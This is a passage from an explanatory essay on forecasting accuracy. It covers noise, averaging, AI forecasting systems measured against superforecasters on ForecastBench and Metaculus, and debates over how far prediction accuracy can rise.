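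Suppose coups occur in 10 percent of the countries on a list. A forecaster who averages 20 percent across the list is biased upward. If the forecaster gives higher probabilities to the countries that go on to have coups, the forecaster has information. If the forecaster gives the same country 15 percent on Monday and 30 percent on Tuesday with no news in between, the difference is noise.

On the one-sided Brier scale, a steady bias of 10 percentage points adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected score. Noise with an SD of 20 points adds 0.2² = 0.04, four times as much, even though it pushes forecasts up as often as down.

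Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project's data to find out how training, teams and the selection of top performers had improved accuracy. All three did so partly by reducing noise. This was surprising because the training was largely about avoiding biases. A rule such as "start from the comparison class" may help mainly because it makes people start from the same place each time.

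A study of 175 forecasters that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe provides some support for this. People whose forecasts were closer to the group's average tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.44 even when closeness and accuracy were measured on different questions. A group average contains little noise, so a person's distance from it partly measures the noise in their own forecasts.

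### Why averaging beats most individuals

In this invented example, four people forecast three events. The first and third happen and the second doesn't. Scores are on the one-sided Brier scale, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | Event 1 (happens) | Event 2 (doesn't) | Event 3 (happens) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 30% | 70% | 0.073 |
| Ben | 90% | 60% | 60% | 0.177 |
| Cleo | 40% | 10% | 90% | 0.127 |
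| Dev | 70% | 20% | 40% | 0.163 |
| Average forecast | 70% | 30% | 65% | 0.101 |

The average forecast beats three of the four people, although it contains no information that they didn't have. Each of them makes at least one poor forecast, and averaging it with the others' forecasts reduces the error. Only Ana does better than the average, and nobody could have known beforehand that she would.

The gain follows an exact rule:

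score of the average forecast = average of the individual scores − average variance of the forecasts

The individual scores average 0.135 and the variance of the forecasts averages 0.034. Subtracting the second from the first gives the average forecast's score, 0.101. A variance can't be negative, so the average forecast can never score worse than the individual forecasts do on average. For a given level of individual accuracy, averaging helps more when the forecasts differ more.

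Averaging forecasts reduces noise but leaves any bias that everyone shares. If ten people's forecasts have independent noise with an SD of 20 percentage points, averaging them cuts the expected squared error from noise from 0.04 to 0.004. If all ten forecasts also share an upward bias of 10 points, the average has the same bias.

The Good Judgment Project combined forecasts by giving more weight to forecasters with good records, then moving the result toward 0 or 100 percent. The argument for this last adjustment is that if several people each hold different evidence for the same conclusion, the group has reason to be more confident than any one member. The method was more than 60 percent more accurate than a plain average of ordinary forecasters, though AI Impacts notes that experts still disagree about the adjustment. It helped much less with superforecasters, who were already accurate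 on their own, and in the second year one of them beat the algorithm.

### How much of the skill is general ability?

The Good Judgment Project's correlation of 0.22 means that intelligence explained about 5 percent of the variance in accuracy among volunteers. The figure would be higher for people in general, who vary more in ability than the volunteers did. The range-restriction formula from the job-performance research gives a rough estimate of how much higher. Even with Hunter's ratio of 1.49, the largest correction in that debate, the correlation rises only to 0.32, or about 10 percent of the variance.

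Most of the gap between the correlation of 0.22 and the 0.67 from the newer test battery must come from differences in the tests and in the kind of forecasting that people did. The newer tests were longer and better chosen, and some of them measure specific skills with probability. Selection alone can't explain the gap, because ability would have to vary four times as much in the general population as among the volunteers.

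How much general ability matters therefore depends on the kind of forecasting. When members of the public answer unfamiliar questions in one sitting, how well they reason probably influences accuracy most, though some of that reasoning is learned technique. Among educated people who forecast for months, general ability matters less than whether they keep updating their forecasts and whom they work with. Teams and training, which an organizer can provide to anyone, together explained slightly more of the variance in accuracy than intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness did.

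The correlation of 0.22 equals the lowest estimate for job performance, so the odds are the same. A forecaster one standard deviation above average in ability would have a better record than an average forecaster about 56 percent of the time. At a correlation of 0.32, the figure is 59 percent. At 0.67, it would be 74 percent if all of that correlation were due to general ability.

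## How do AI systems compare with the best human forecasters?

In 2026 the best AI forecasting systems roughly matched the best human forecasters. The remaining gap in the two main comparisons is small enough to be due to chance. The AI systems reached this level with techniques much like those that helped volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, such as looking up similar past cases and averaging several estimates.

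### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters consist of a general-purpose language model, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, and a program called a scaffold that takes the model through a research procedure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a leading system, built by the company Cassi AI. It works in four steps:

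1. The system splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
2. It retrieves recent material and drops whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several language models each make a forecast.
4. Another model reads their reasoning and settles on a final probability.

Simpler designs also work. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs bots that search the news, feed the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, make five forecasts and combine them. Before giving a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each possible answer. The prompt includes the advice that good forecasters lean toward the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

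*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares forecasts from two AI systems with one from a human superforecaster. The blogger asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it produced an answer citing 212 sources and put the chance at 7 percent, mainly because several difficult things would all have to go right. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8 percent, and the human superforecaster said 5 to 10 percent. The three estimates agree closely, but nobody will know until 2040 whether any of them was good.

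The scaffold has become more important. The best of Metaculus's simple bots came 2nd out of 96 in its bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025, but the best one came 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Astral Codex Ten cites a Metaculus estimate that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

### ForecastBench and the July 2026 result

ForecastBench releases new questions every two weeks, all about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. Each round now has 500 questions, split evenly between dataset questions and market questions. A program writes the dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics and conflict records. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. The market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030,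 come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The two types count equally toward the overall score.

The human scores come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. Karger and colleagues found that the superforecasters' median forecast was clearly more accurate than the best of the 17 language models tested. The gap had shrunk by October 2025, when Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (one-sided Brier scores, adjusted for difficulty; lower is better). Over the previous year, language models had overtaken the median forecast from members of the public, which fell from second place to 22nd.

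In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system had a *p*-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 41 percent of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. A test with too little data can give a high *p*-value even when there is a real difference, so these results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters.

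Cassi's system also became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, but the institute considers market questions the better test of humanlike skill. Looking up many figures helps with dataset questions, which suits language models, while market questions more often require judgment about one-off events.

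### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. The company's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that AI systems keep improving while the human scores stay fixed. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, also written for the company, adds that the newer systems have answered none of the questions that the superforecasters answered.

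ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions. On a market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. According to Dominus, the superforecasters scored 0.083 on the 57 market questions that have resolved, beating the market's 0.100 by 0.017. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on a different, later set of questions. On dataset questions, the benchmark estimates difficulty from how other forecasters did.

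The market comparison assumes that beating the market by a given margin was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. This could be wrong if, for example, one year's set had more questions with market prices near 50 percent, where forecasters tend to do better against the market. Dominus corrected for this, which changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

The small number of human forecasts is a bigger problem. With 57 questions, the superforecasters' true lead over the market could plausibly be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.035. That range includes results much worse and much better than Cassi's.

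AI developers also get many attempts, which superforecasters raised as a concern, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. ForecastBench had tested 527 entries by August 2026, so the highest score will partly reflect luck. But luck is a less convincing explanation when several developers' systems have similar scores.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it has announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, which would fix that problem. Good Judgment wants bigger changes, including questions from real decision-makers and forecasts that people can update.

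### Copying the market

On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, the prompts for market questions include a recent market price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, the top model in 2025, mostly repeated that price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. Good Judgment argues that newer systems may be doing something similar.

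Dominus worked out what a pure copier would score. ForecastBench now reports an index on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess:

index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price shown in the prompt | 70.9 |
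| Submitting the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Ordinary models get nearly all of their skill from the market price, and they would do better if they submitted it unchanged. Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Copying can't explain Cassi's score, though, because even a system that looked up and copied the latest price would score about four points lower. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

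It is less certain that anyone beats the market. After Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, no entry beat it by a statistically significant margin. Without that correction, the *p*-value is 0.004 for Cassi's lead and 0.017 for the superforecasters'. Dominus thinks it fair to use the uncorrected values because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi because its score was high, so 0.004 overstates the evidence.

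Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onward. Good Judgment says that the superforecasters did better than the AI system, which only matched the market and whose written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters kept the probability of a cut at 100 percent, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI system's dipped below 90.

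That edge is small, since a forecast of 100 percent beats one of 92 percent by 0.08², or about 0.006 on the Brier scale, if the event happens. The Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, and in a short run without surprises the most confident forecaster will look best. Still, the result is consistent with ForecastBench, where matching a market takes no judgment and beating one is rare even among the top entries.

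### Metaculus's matches between professionals and bots

Metaculus runs the kind of contest that Hatch asks for, in which both sides answer the same questions at about the same time. Its professional forecasters have excellent records on the site. In spring 2026, ten of them answered 99 questions drawn at random from a larger tournament for bots. The opposing team was the ten bots that had done best on the tournament's other questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had 90 minutes. Neither side could see the other's answers. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

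The score for each question depends on the probability that each team gave to what happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the professionals give an event a 70 percent chance, the bots give it 60 percent, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.70), or −15.4. A score of zero means a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average scores for every season so far. The last column converts them into probabilities.

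| Season | Bot team's average score | Equivalent bot forecast when professionals say 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The professionals have won every match, but their last two leads were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935 in the summer). The spring match is better evidence that the teams are close, even though the summer score is closer to zero, because the spring margin of error was about 3.6 points either way, compared with about 6 in the summer (inferred from the *p*-value).

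Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. They took nine of the top ten places in spring, and the top four and six of the top ten in summer. The teams still tied, probably because averaging helped the bots more. The professionals could see one another's answers, so theirs probably had less independent error for averaging to cancel out. Making a team larger isn't enough to improve it, though. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 because so many of them were poor.

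Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters on ForecastBench worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The complaint has some merit, since teamwork and updating both helped a lot in the Good Judgment Project. But the human score on ForecastBench is the median forecast of 39 people, so it already benefits from averaging, and Cassi's system is in effect a small crowd of models. In the matches where Metaculus let its professionals confer, the bots still came close.

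Hatch objects that Metaculus's professionals are not certified superforecasters, and three days leaves little time for the patient updating that the best volunteers did. Nobody has yet tested an AI system against a superforecasting team that follows the news for months. In July, before Metaculus published the two close results, Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's earlier matches as evidence that professionals led by a large margin.

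### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, humans and bots compete individually in one open tournament of about 50 questions. Humans came first and second in spring 2026, and Preseen's bot came third. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives the leaders of the summer Cup on August 20, while it was still running:

| Place | Forecaster | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 661 |
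| 2 | benshindel (human) | 621 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus (human) | 588 |
| 4 | cassi (bot) | 557 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533 |

Bots held five of the top ten places. Earlier in the summer, Metaculus's forecasters had given a bot a 15 percent chance of winning.

Rankings based on fifty questions depend a lot on luck. According to Astral Codex Ten, only two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to about 40th. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, says such placings are more like exhibition results than a strict head-to-head test.

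He thinks the main advantage of AI systems is how much research they can do. Half an hour of their research would take him a week, so they can base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies where a person would need a hunch. For a question in the spring or summer Cup, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This research capacity makes AI forecasters valuable even if they are only as accurate as people. One company founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If that is true, speed probably contributed a good deal, because a bot can bet on hundreds of markets a week. Founders whose bots lost money are also less likely to talk about it.

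### Are more capable models better forecasters?

Among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, intelligence correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.22. The correlations are much higher for AI models, with benchmark scores used in place of intelligence tests. In the original ForecastBench data, Karger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between accuracy and a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used an index that combines many benchmarks. The index correlated with accuracy at 0.68 across 23 models on ForecastBench, and at 0.48 across 30 models that forecast events in a computer strategy game.

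The human and AI figures aren't directly comparable, because the models vary far more in ability than the volunteers did. They range from weak models that their makers have long since replaced to the best of their day.

Metaculus has cleaner evidence on the effect of reasoning. It ran two versions of each of eight models, with the same prompt but different amounts of reasoning before the answer. The version that reasoned more scored higher in all eight pairs. If reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, that would happen about once in 256 tries. The pairs were not fully independent, however, because they all answered the same questions.

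The studies differ on which abilities matter. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a contest to predict how new business ventures would do, accuracy tracked scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert reasoning, more closely than scores on general knowledge or programming. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026), models forecast social trends. General benchmark performance explained 60 percent of the variance in their performance, but scores on a test of multi-step reasoning were almost uncorrelated with it (0.04), compared with 0.36 for a test of knowledge. The best model was right 65 percent of the time, and the paper estimates that another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much training computation. That estimate is based on fairly small, older models and covers only initial training, not other ways to improve, such as longer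 reasoning and better scaffolds.

More capable models also do worse on one kind of problem. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, studied quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop growing, such as cases in an epidemic. They asked models for a range of possible values rather than a yes or no. The models went wrong at the 90th percentile, the value they gave the outcome a 90 percent chance of staying below.

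Suppose a disease has 1,000 cases a day and is spreading fast. A cautious model puts its 90th percentile at 5,000 cases and a bold one puts it at 500,000. Then the outbreak fades and cases fall to 800. When the outcome is lower than the 90th percentile, the penalty is a tenth of the distance between them:

cautious model: 0.1 × (5,000 − 800) = 420

bold model: 0.1 × (500,000 − 800) = 49,920

If both had given a 70 percent chance that cases would exceed 1,000, their Brier scores on that yes-or-no question would be identical.

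In 50 simulated epidemics that public-health measures brought under control, more capable models made less accurate forecasts (the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62). They detected the accelerating growth but extrapolated it too far. When growth was linear before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61.

Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on Covid, US house prices and hyperinflation. They had chosen those episodes because growth stopped in them, and that choice might have produced the result. But the pattern also appeared in 1,339 measles seasons in US states, which they had not chosen for that reason. More capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

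Telling the models what the numbers represented removed the problem for Covid but didn't help for hyperinflation. One Claude model's output for Brazilian prices in the late 1980s included the possibility that a currency reform would stabilize them, but its forecast still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

The models in the real-data tests could do little reasoning and couldn't search the news, so a full forecasting system might avoid such errors. ForecastBench doesn't test this because it has only yes-or-no questions, though the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges in fall 2026. About a quarter of the questions in Metaculus's spring match required numerical answers, and the bots still came close to the professionals, but those questions resolved within months.

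### Forecasting AI itself

Good forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The superforecasters' forecast gets a Brier score of 0.95 on the one-sided scale, where 1 is the worst possible score.

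A well-calibrated forecaster will also get about one in 43 such forecasts wrong, so a single miss proves little. But there have been other misses, including some about forecasting itself. Bastani and colleagues mention that Nate Silver, a well-known American forecaster, expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models still couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, and changed his mind within a year. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in ForecastBench scores and projected that AI would match top human forecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The July announcement came four months before their central date.

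Astral Codex Ten notes that AI experts have sometimes predicted AI progress better than superforecasters have. Superforecasters' usual habits may partly explain this. They start from past frequencies and lean toward the status quo, which works well for coups and elections, but a technology that improves quickly has few useful precedents.

AI forecasters could easily make the same mistake. Metaculus's bots are explicitly instructed to favor the status quo, and a language model's background knowledge of AI ends with its training data, so it will start from an outdated picture unless it searches well. But the more capable models in Merrill's experiments tended to overshoot when given only a series of fast-growing numbers.

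## How much better than the best humans can any forecaster be?

AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters. Whether they keep improving depends partly on how predictable the world is. Nobody, however clever, can predict a fair coin toss with more than 50 percent accuracy, but it is much harder to say how close anyone has come to the limit for elections, wars or prices.

### Irreducible uncertainty

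Irreducible uncertainty is the part of an outcome that no forecaster could predict from the information available at the time. It limits how low any forecaster's average Brier score can go. If an event has a true chance of 60 percent and a perfect forecaster knows this, the forecaster's average score on the one-sided scale is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering "50 percent".

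In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*:

expected score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster can shrink the second part to zero by getting the odds right, but can do nothing about the first.

| True chance | Best possible score | Gain over always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.24 |

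Nobody can observe *p*, because an event either happens or doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events a 60 percent chance each, and 60 of them happen. If every event really had a 60 percent chance, the forecaster's score of 0.24 is the best possible. If half had a 90 percent chance and half had 30 percent, someone able to tell them apart would have averaged 0.15. The forecaster's record is the same in both cases, so the surest way to find out that it left room for improvement is for someone to beat it.

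The floor also depends on what information the forecaster has. An election that looks like 60–40 to anyone reading the polls may look like 95–5 to someone with a much better poll. An AI system that reads a thousand more documents than a person could therefore have a lower floor and get a better score. It still couldn't use information that doesn't exist yet, such as a decision that a president will make on a whim next week.

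### How small errors grow in the weather

Scientists have studied the limits of prediction most closely in weather forecasting. The atmosphere is chaotic, so two nearly identical states drift apart until they are no more alike than two random days from the same season. Every forecast starts from slightly wrong measurements, so it eventually becomes useless, even if the forecaster understands the physics perfectly.

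In the simplest kind of chaos, errors double at a fixed interval. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the well-known two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. At that rate, measurements ten times as accurate would allow 3.3 more doublings, adding about 17 days to the forecast. Each further tenfold improvement would add about another 17 days, though it would be harder to achieve.

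Small errors seem to matter more in the real atmosphere. A thunderstorm changes much faster than a weather system the size of a country, so errors at the smallest scales grow fastest and then spread to larger ones. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described in 1969. It means that each improvement in the measurements extends the forecast by less than the one before. If halving the error added four days, halving it again added two, the next halving added one, and so on, the total gain would never exceed eight days. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days.

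Current forecasts fall well short of that. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well Pangu-Weather, a leading AI weather model, predicts the large-scale pressure pattern about five kilometers up. They counted a forecast as useful as long as its predicted departures from normal weather had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual ones. The best version's forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. AI models now beat the best physics-based models on most common measures with far less computing, so better methods have clearly helped, but they have not made forecasts a month ahead routine.

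Two weeks may not be the true limit. Averages of many forecast runs keep some skill for about 23 days. Vonich and Hakim took 732 forecasts for 2020 from GraphCast, another AI weather model, and adjusted the starting conditions to fit each forecast to the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86 percent, and in a smaller set of runs some skill lasted beyond 30 days.

Forecasters can't make this adjustment in advance, because it requires knowing how the weather turned out. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21 percent, on day four, so much of the adjustment had apparently compensated for GraphCast's own flaws. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they changed the starting conditions only where the change helped both models,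 and put the remaining corrections into GraphCast. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64 percent to 10 percent, which suggests that at least some of the adjustment corrects real errors in the measurements.

Confident claims about the limits of forecasting can be wrong. Pangu-Weather and competing models learned to forecast the weather well from about 40 years of past weather data alone. Lorenz and others had doubted that anyone could do this, and one estimate put the necessary data at about 10³⁰ years. That estimate assumed a cruder method of looking for a past day that closely resembled today.

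Small changes can presumably have large effects in politics too. A bullet that passes an inch to one side of a president can change the next decade. But nobody can run a country twice from slightly different starting points to see how fast the two versions diverge, as meteorologists do with their models. People also react to forecasts, unlike the weather. Weather forecasting shows that a hard limit can exist and that much better information may extend it by only a few days, but it doesn't show how far ahead anyone could forecast wars.

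### The case for a low ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that chess is a misleading guide to superhuman AI. They think computers far outperform people at chess because it rewards fast calculation, which few real tasks do. In many other areas, they argued, irreducible error is high and people already perform close to the limit it sets. As a test case, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple software tools.

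Narayanan and Kapoor were unusually brave to make a prediction that others can check, but "meaningfully" is vague. They concede that they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration, and they don't measure the irreducible error. So far, AI systems are roughly level with the best people. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it would also be true if AI systems were on their way to overtaking people.

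The best numbers for a low ceiling are older. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, wanted to know how much better prediction markets are than much simpler methods. They looked at over 7,000 professional American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films. The simple model for sports used only the home team's usual advantage and the two teams' recent records. In football the home team wins 58 percent of the time, so:

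chance that the home team wins = 0.58 + (home team's win rate − visitors' win rate) / 2

If the home team has won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors have won 8, the model estimates the home team's chance of winning as 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50)/2, or about 70 percent. It leaves out injuries, weather and everything else. For films, the model used the number of screens and web searches. The table shows each method's root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared miss), a measure of its typical error.

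| What they predicted | Crudest guess | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, final margin in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Baseball, chance of a home win | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Films, natural log of revenue | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The markets beat the simple models by 3 percent for football and 6 percent for films. Polls did about as well as the markets. One poll paid people online three cents a prediction, with no reward for being right, and it was almost as accurate as the Las Vegas betting market after the researchers excluded answers from people who said they weren't confident.

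A betting market, a crowd of strangers and a formula with three numbers in it all ended up with nearly the same error, so there may be little room left for improvement. Daniel Reeves, one of the researchers, has since drawn that conclusion about forecasting in general. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he compares most predictions to predicting next month's weather and expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at them. He limits this claim to the next couple of years and allows that a true superintelligence might be different. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most other things.

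Still, the 2010 study compared existing methods only with one another, not with the best possible forecast, so it can't show whether anyone could have done better. The methods may have agreed because they drew on much the same public information. For films, the market's error was large. It was 0.65 on the log scale, which means the market was typically off by a factor of about 1.9 and might have expected $20 million from a film that made $38 million.

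The gap between markets and other methods also varies by field. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2010), in *Corporate prediction markets*, found that markets inside Google, Ford and a third company had squared error as much as 25 percent lower than the experts' forecasts. In the 2010 study that compared markets with a formula, the markets' squared error was about 6 percent lower for football and 11 percent lower for films. The comparison is loose because the company markets were measured against experts, and 25 percent was their best result rather than the typical one.

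### Why sports may be a bad guide

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to Reeves in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026). He estimates about a 70 percent chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters.

His main objection is that people design sports to be unpredictable. Leagues cap salaries and give the worst teams the first pick of new players, because nobody would pay to watch a game whose result they already knew. Even a large advance in forecasting will therefore look small in sports. In football, knowing which teams were playing and how good they were cut the typical error by 0.8 points, and using the market cut it by another 0.4. (Alexander calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard.) The market's additional gain was half as large as the gain from knowing the teams and their quality, which makes the 3 percent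 figure look more impressive.

Goel and colleagues had foreseen part of this objection. They repeated the football analysis using only games between a winning team and a losing one, which were 37 percent of the total. The simple model's error was 13.5 points and the two markets' errors were 13.0 and 13.2, so the markets' lead stayed small even in these games. Alexander wasn't convinced, but he asked an AI system to repeat the study with recent bets from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. It reported almost the same result as in 2010, even though the markets now have far more money in them. He says he couldn't follow its reasoning and can't vouch for the result. If the result is right, it supports Reeves, at least on sports.

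A limit on forecasting accuracy estimated from sports can't apply to geopolitics. Sports markets beat a forecast of 50 percent on every question by about 0.04 on the Brier scale. On Metaculus questions, which are mostly geopolitical, professional forecasters beat it by about 0.13, roughly three times as much.

This argument is a good reason not to borrow a number from sports, but it gives little support for a high ceiling, because it measures how much uncertainty the professionals have removed rather than how much is left. Always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25, so the professionals must score about 0.12 and the sports markets about 0.21. The most anyone could still gain is therefore smaller in geopolitics than in sports. Some of the professionals' 0.13 improvement also took no skill. Alexander's own example of an easy question is whether the United States will bomb Canada next month,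 on which anyone can improve on the 50 percent answer by nearly the full 0.25.

Other evidence suggests that the ceiling isn't that close. Irreducible uncertainty makes forecasts miss in both directions, so a forecaster who keeps missing in the same direction has a bias that someone could in principle correct. Forecasts of AI progress, for example, have repeatedly been too low. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the best human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. De Neufville reports that AI forecasters also fail to open some web pages that people can read, sometimes misapply probability, and are sometimes too sure of their reasoning. Fixing these faults should improve their scores, though nobody knows by how much.

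*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues more generally that people can't tell how random the world is from their own level of understanding. Its example is protein shape prediction, where accuracy had stuck at about 40 percent until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90. A protein usually folds into the same shape every time, so there was an answer to find, though forecasters at the 40 percent stage might well have blamed their errors on chance. The result of an election two years from now, by contrast, partly depends on decisions nobody has made yet.

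### Alexander's three anchors

Alexander then tries to estimate how good a forecaster could get. He uses a scale loosely based on Metaculus's scores, on which GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, gets 0 and a perfect forecaster gets 100. The best AI forecasters score about 30 and professional human forecasters about 35. He puts Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters with good tools, somewhere between 40 and 50. He doesn't know how far AI could rise above that, so he uses three past improvements as "anchors" and asks what would happen if AI improved on people by as much.

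For the sports anchor, he assumes that AI will beat the best people by as much as prediction markets beat simple models in the 2010 study. After conversion between scales, that margin gives a ceiling of 56.

The Samotsvety anchor is based on the assumption that AI will beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary professionals. Samotsvety is at 50, 15 points above ordinary professionals, which would put the ceiling at 65.

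Alexander's last anchor comes from chess. When a computer first beat the world champion, in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to give humans the advantage again. The handicap needed has since grown to about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three on the assumption that computers are still improving. Three pawns is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He treats that gap as equal to the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals, and arrives at a ceiling of about 85.

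He translates these scores into something more familiar. Take markets where the price is 50 percent, set by traders somewhere between the professionals and Samotsvety, and look only at the events that go on to happen. A forecaster at each ceiling would have given those events the following chances on average:

| Anchor | Ceiling | Average confidence in events that happen | Typical distance from the market's 50% | Brier score (market: 0.25) |
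|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 56 | 54% | 14 points | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 17 points | 0.22 |
| Chess | 85 | 62% | 24 points | 0.19 |

Alexander didn't give the last two columns, but they follow from his figures if both the forecaster and the market are well calibrated. They show that a forecaster who averages 54 percent when the market is at 50 can disagree with the market by 14 points every time, which is a lot. Suppose the market gives 200 events a 50 percent chance each, and a well-calibrated forecaster gives half of them a 64 percent chance and the other half a 36 percent chance. Then 64 of the first group happen and 36 of the second. The forecaster's average probability for the 100 events that happened was (64 × 64 + 36 × 36)/100, or about 54 percent. Yet disagreeing that much only lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.23, and even the chess anchor leaves three quarters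 of the market's squared error.

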